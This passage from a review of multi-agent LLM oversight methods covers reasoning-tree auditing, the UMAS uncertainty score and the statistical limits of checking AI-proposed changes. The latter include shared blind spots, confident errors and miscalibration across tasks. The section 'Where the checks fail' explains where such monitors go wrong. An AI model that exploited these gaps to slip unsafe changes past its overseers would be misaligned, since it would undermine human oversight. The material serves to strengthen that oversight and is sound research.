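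With four models, this raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on judging which response people prefer, from 89.3% to 90.4% on general knowledge, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predicting who would leave a maternal health programme. On general knowledge questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong option, it raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%. Ai and colleagues' methods learn from agreement between models, so if most models share a mistake, the methods can overrate those models' accuracy.

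*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges the agents' reasoning steps in a tree, where agents that reason alike share a branch. Wherever the branches split, a separate model compares the next few steps on each side and picks the better-supported side. This method was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote on average across four multi-agent systems and four question sets.

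The method helps most when the majority is wrong but a minority is right. A majority vote always fails in these cases, while the method found the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% of the time on competition mathematics. It also kept 97% and 92%, respectively, of the answers the majority got right. The gains were smaller for stronger models. The strongest of the three compared gained 0.4 to 0.7 points on school mathematics. If every agent makes the same mistake, there may be no disagreement to audit, and Yang and colleagues say the method then has little to work with.

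**Uncertainty over the whole discussion.** In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use the token probabilities of every message in a debate, not just the last one. Each agent's confidence score changes from round to round according to

$$c_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,c_{\text{old}} + w\,c_{\text{message}}$$

where $c_{\text{message}}$ is the log-probability of its latest message. The weight $w$ is larger if the agents it listened to were more confident than it was. The system's uncertainty is the average of these scores over all agents and rounds, with the sign reversed.

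With Llama 4 Scout, a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one 74.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% for the best existing method. With GPT-4o mini, the figures were 74.0% and 64.9%. An unweighted average of the message scores reached 70.3% with Llama 4 Scout and 71.5% with GPT-4o mini, so most of the improvement came from using the whole discussion. This is another reason for an overseer to keep the early messages.

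The method requires access to token probabilities and assumes that the agents cooperate. It also treats confidence as a sign of credibility, so a confident mistake can gain influence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect a mistake that all agents make confidently.

### Where the checks fail

Checking a high threshold takes many labelled cases. To confirm with 95% confidence that changes with a pooled probability above 0.95 are safe at least 95% of the time, an overseer needs 59 such changes, all of them safe, since $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. If one was unsafe, the overseer needs 93. A threshold of 0.99 requires 299 changes without a failure, and 0.999 requires about 3,000. A team that has reviewed only a few dozen changes can't justify probabilities this high from its record.

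Shared mistakes are even harder to find when failures are rare. If 1% of changes are unsafe, 1,000 past changes include only about ten unsafe ones. If the agents share a blind spot that makes them all miss 20% of unsafe changes, there is an 11% chance that none of those ten reveals it. The overseer can add deliberate faults to get more examples, as Li and Hai did in their mathematics and code review tests. But agents that catch planted faults may still miss the kinds that people or other models introduce by accident.

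A good record on one task may also be weak evidence of reliability on another. Hossain and colleagues had GPT, Claude and Grok judge responses, and found that their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time on a general set but 68.0% of the time on a set of safety-related comparisons. The correlation between the models' errors hardly changed, at 0.56 and 0.60. A discount for shared errors might therefore have worked on both sets, while a calibration curve fitted to the first would have made the models far too confident on the second. A curve could fail in the same way when a builder changes the models, the prompts or the type of code.

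The overseer's decisions can distort the record too. If people investigate only the changes it holds back, nobody learns how many approved changes were unsafe. The overseer should therefore send a random sample of approved changes for a thorough check, including some that every agent considered safe.
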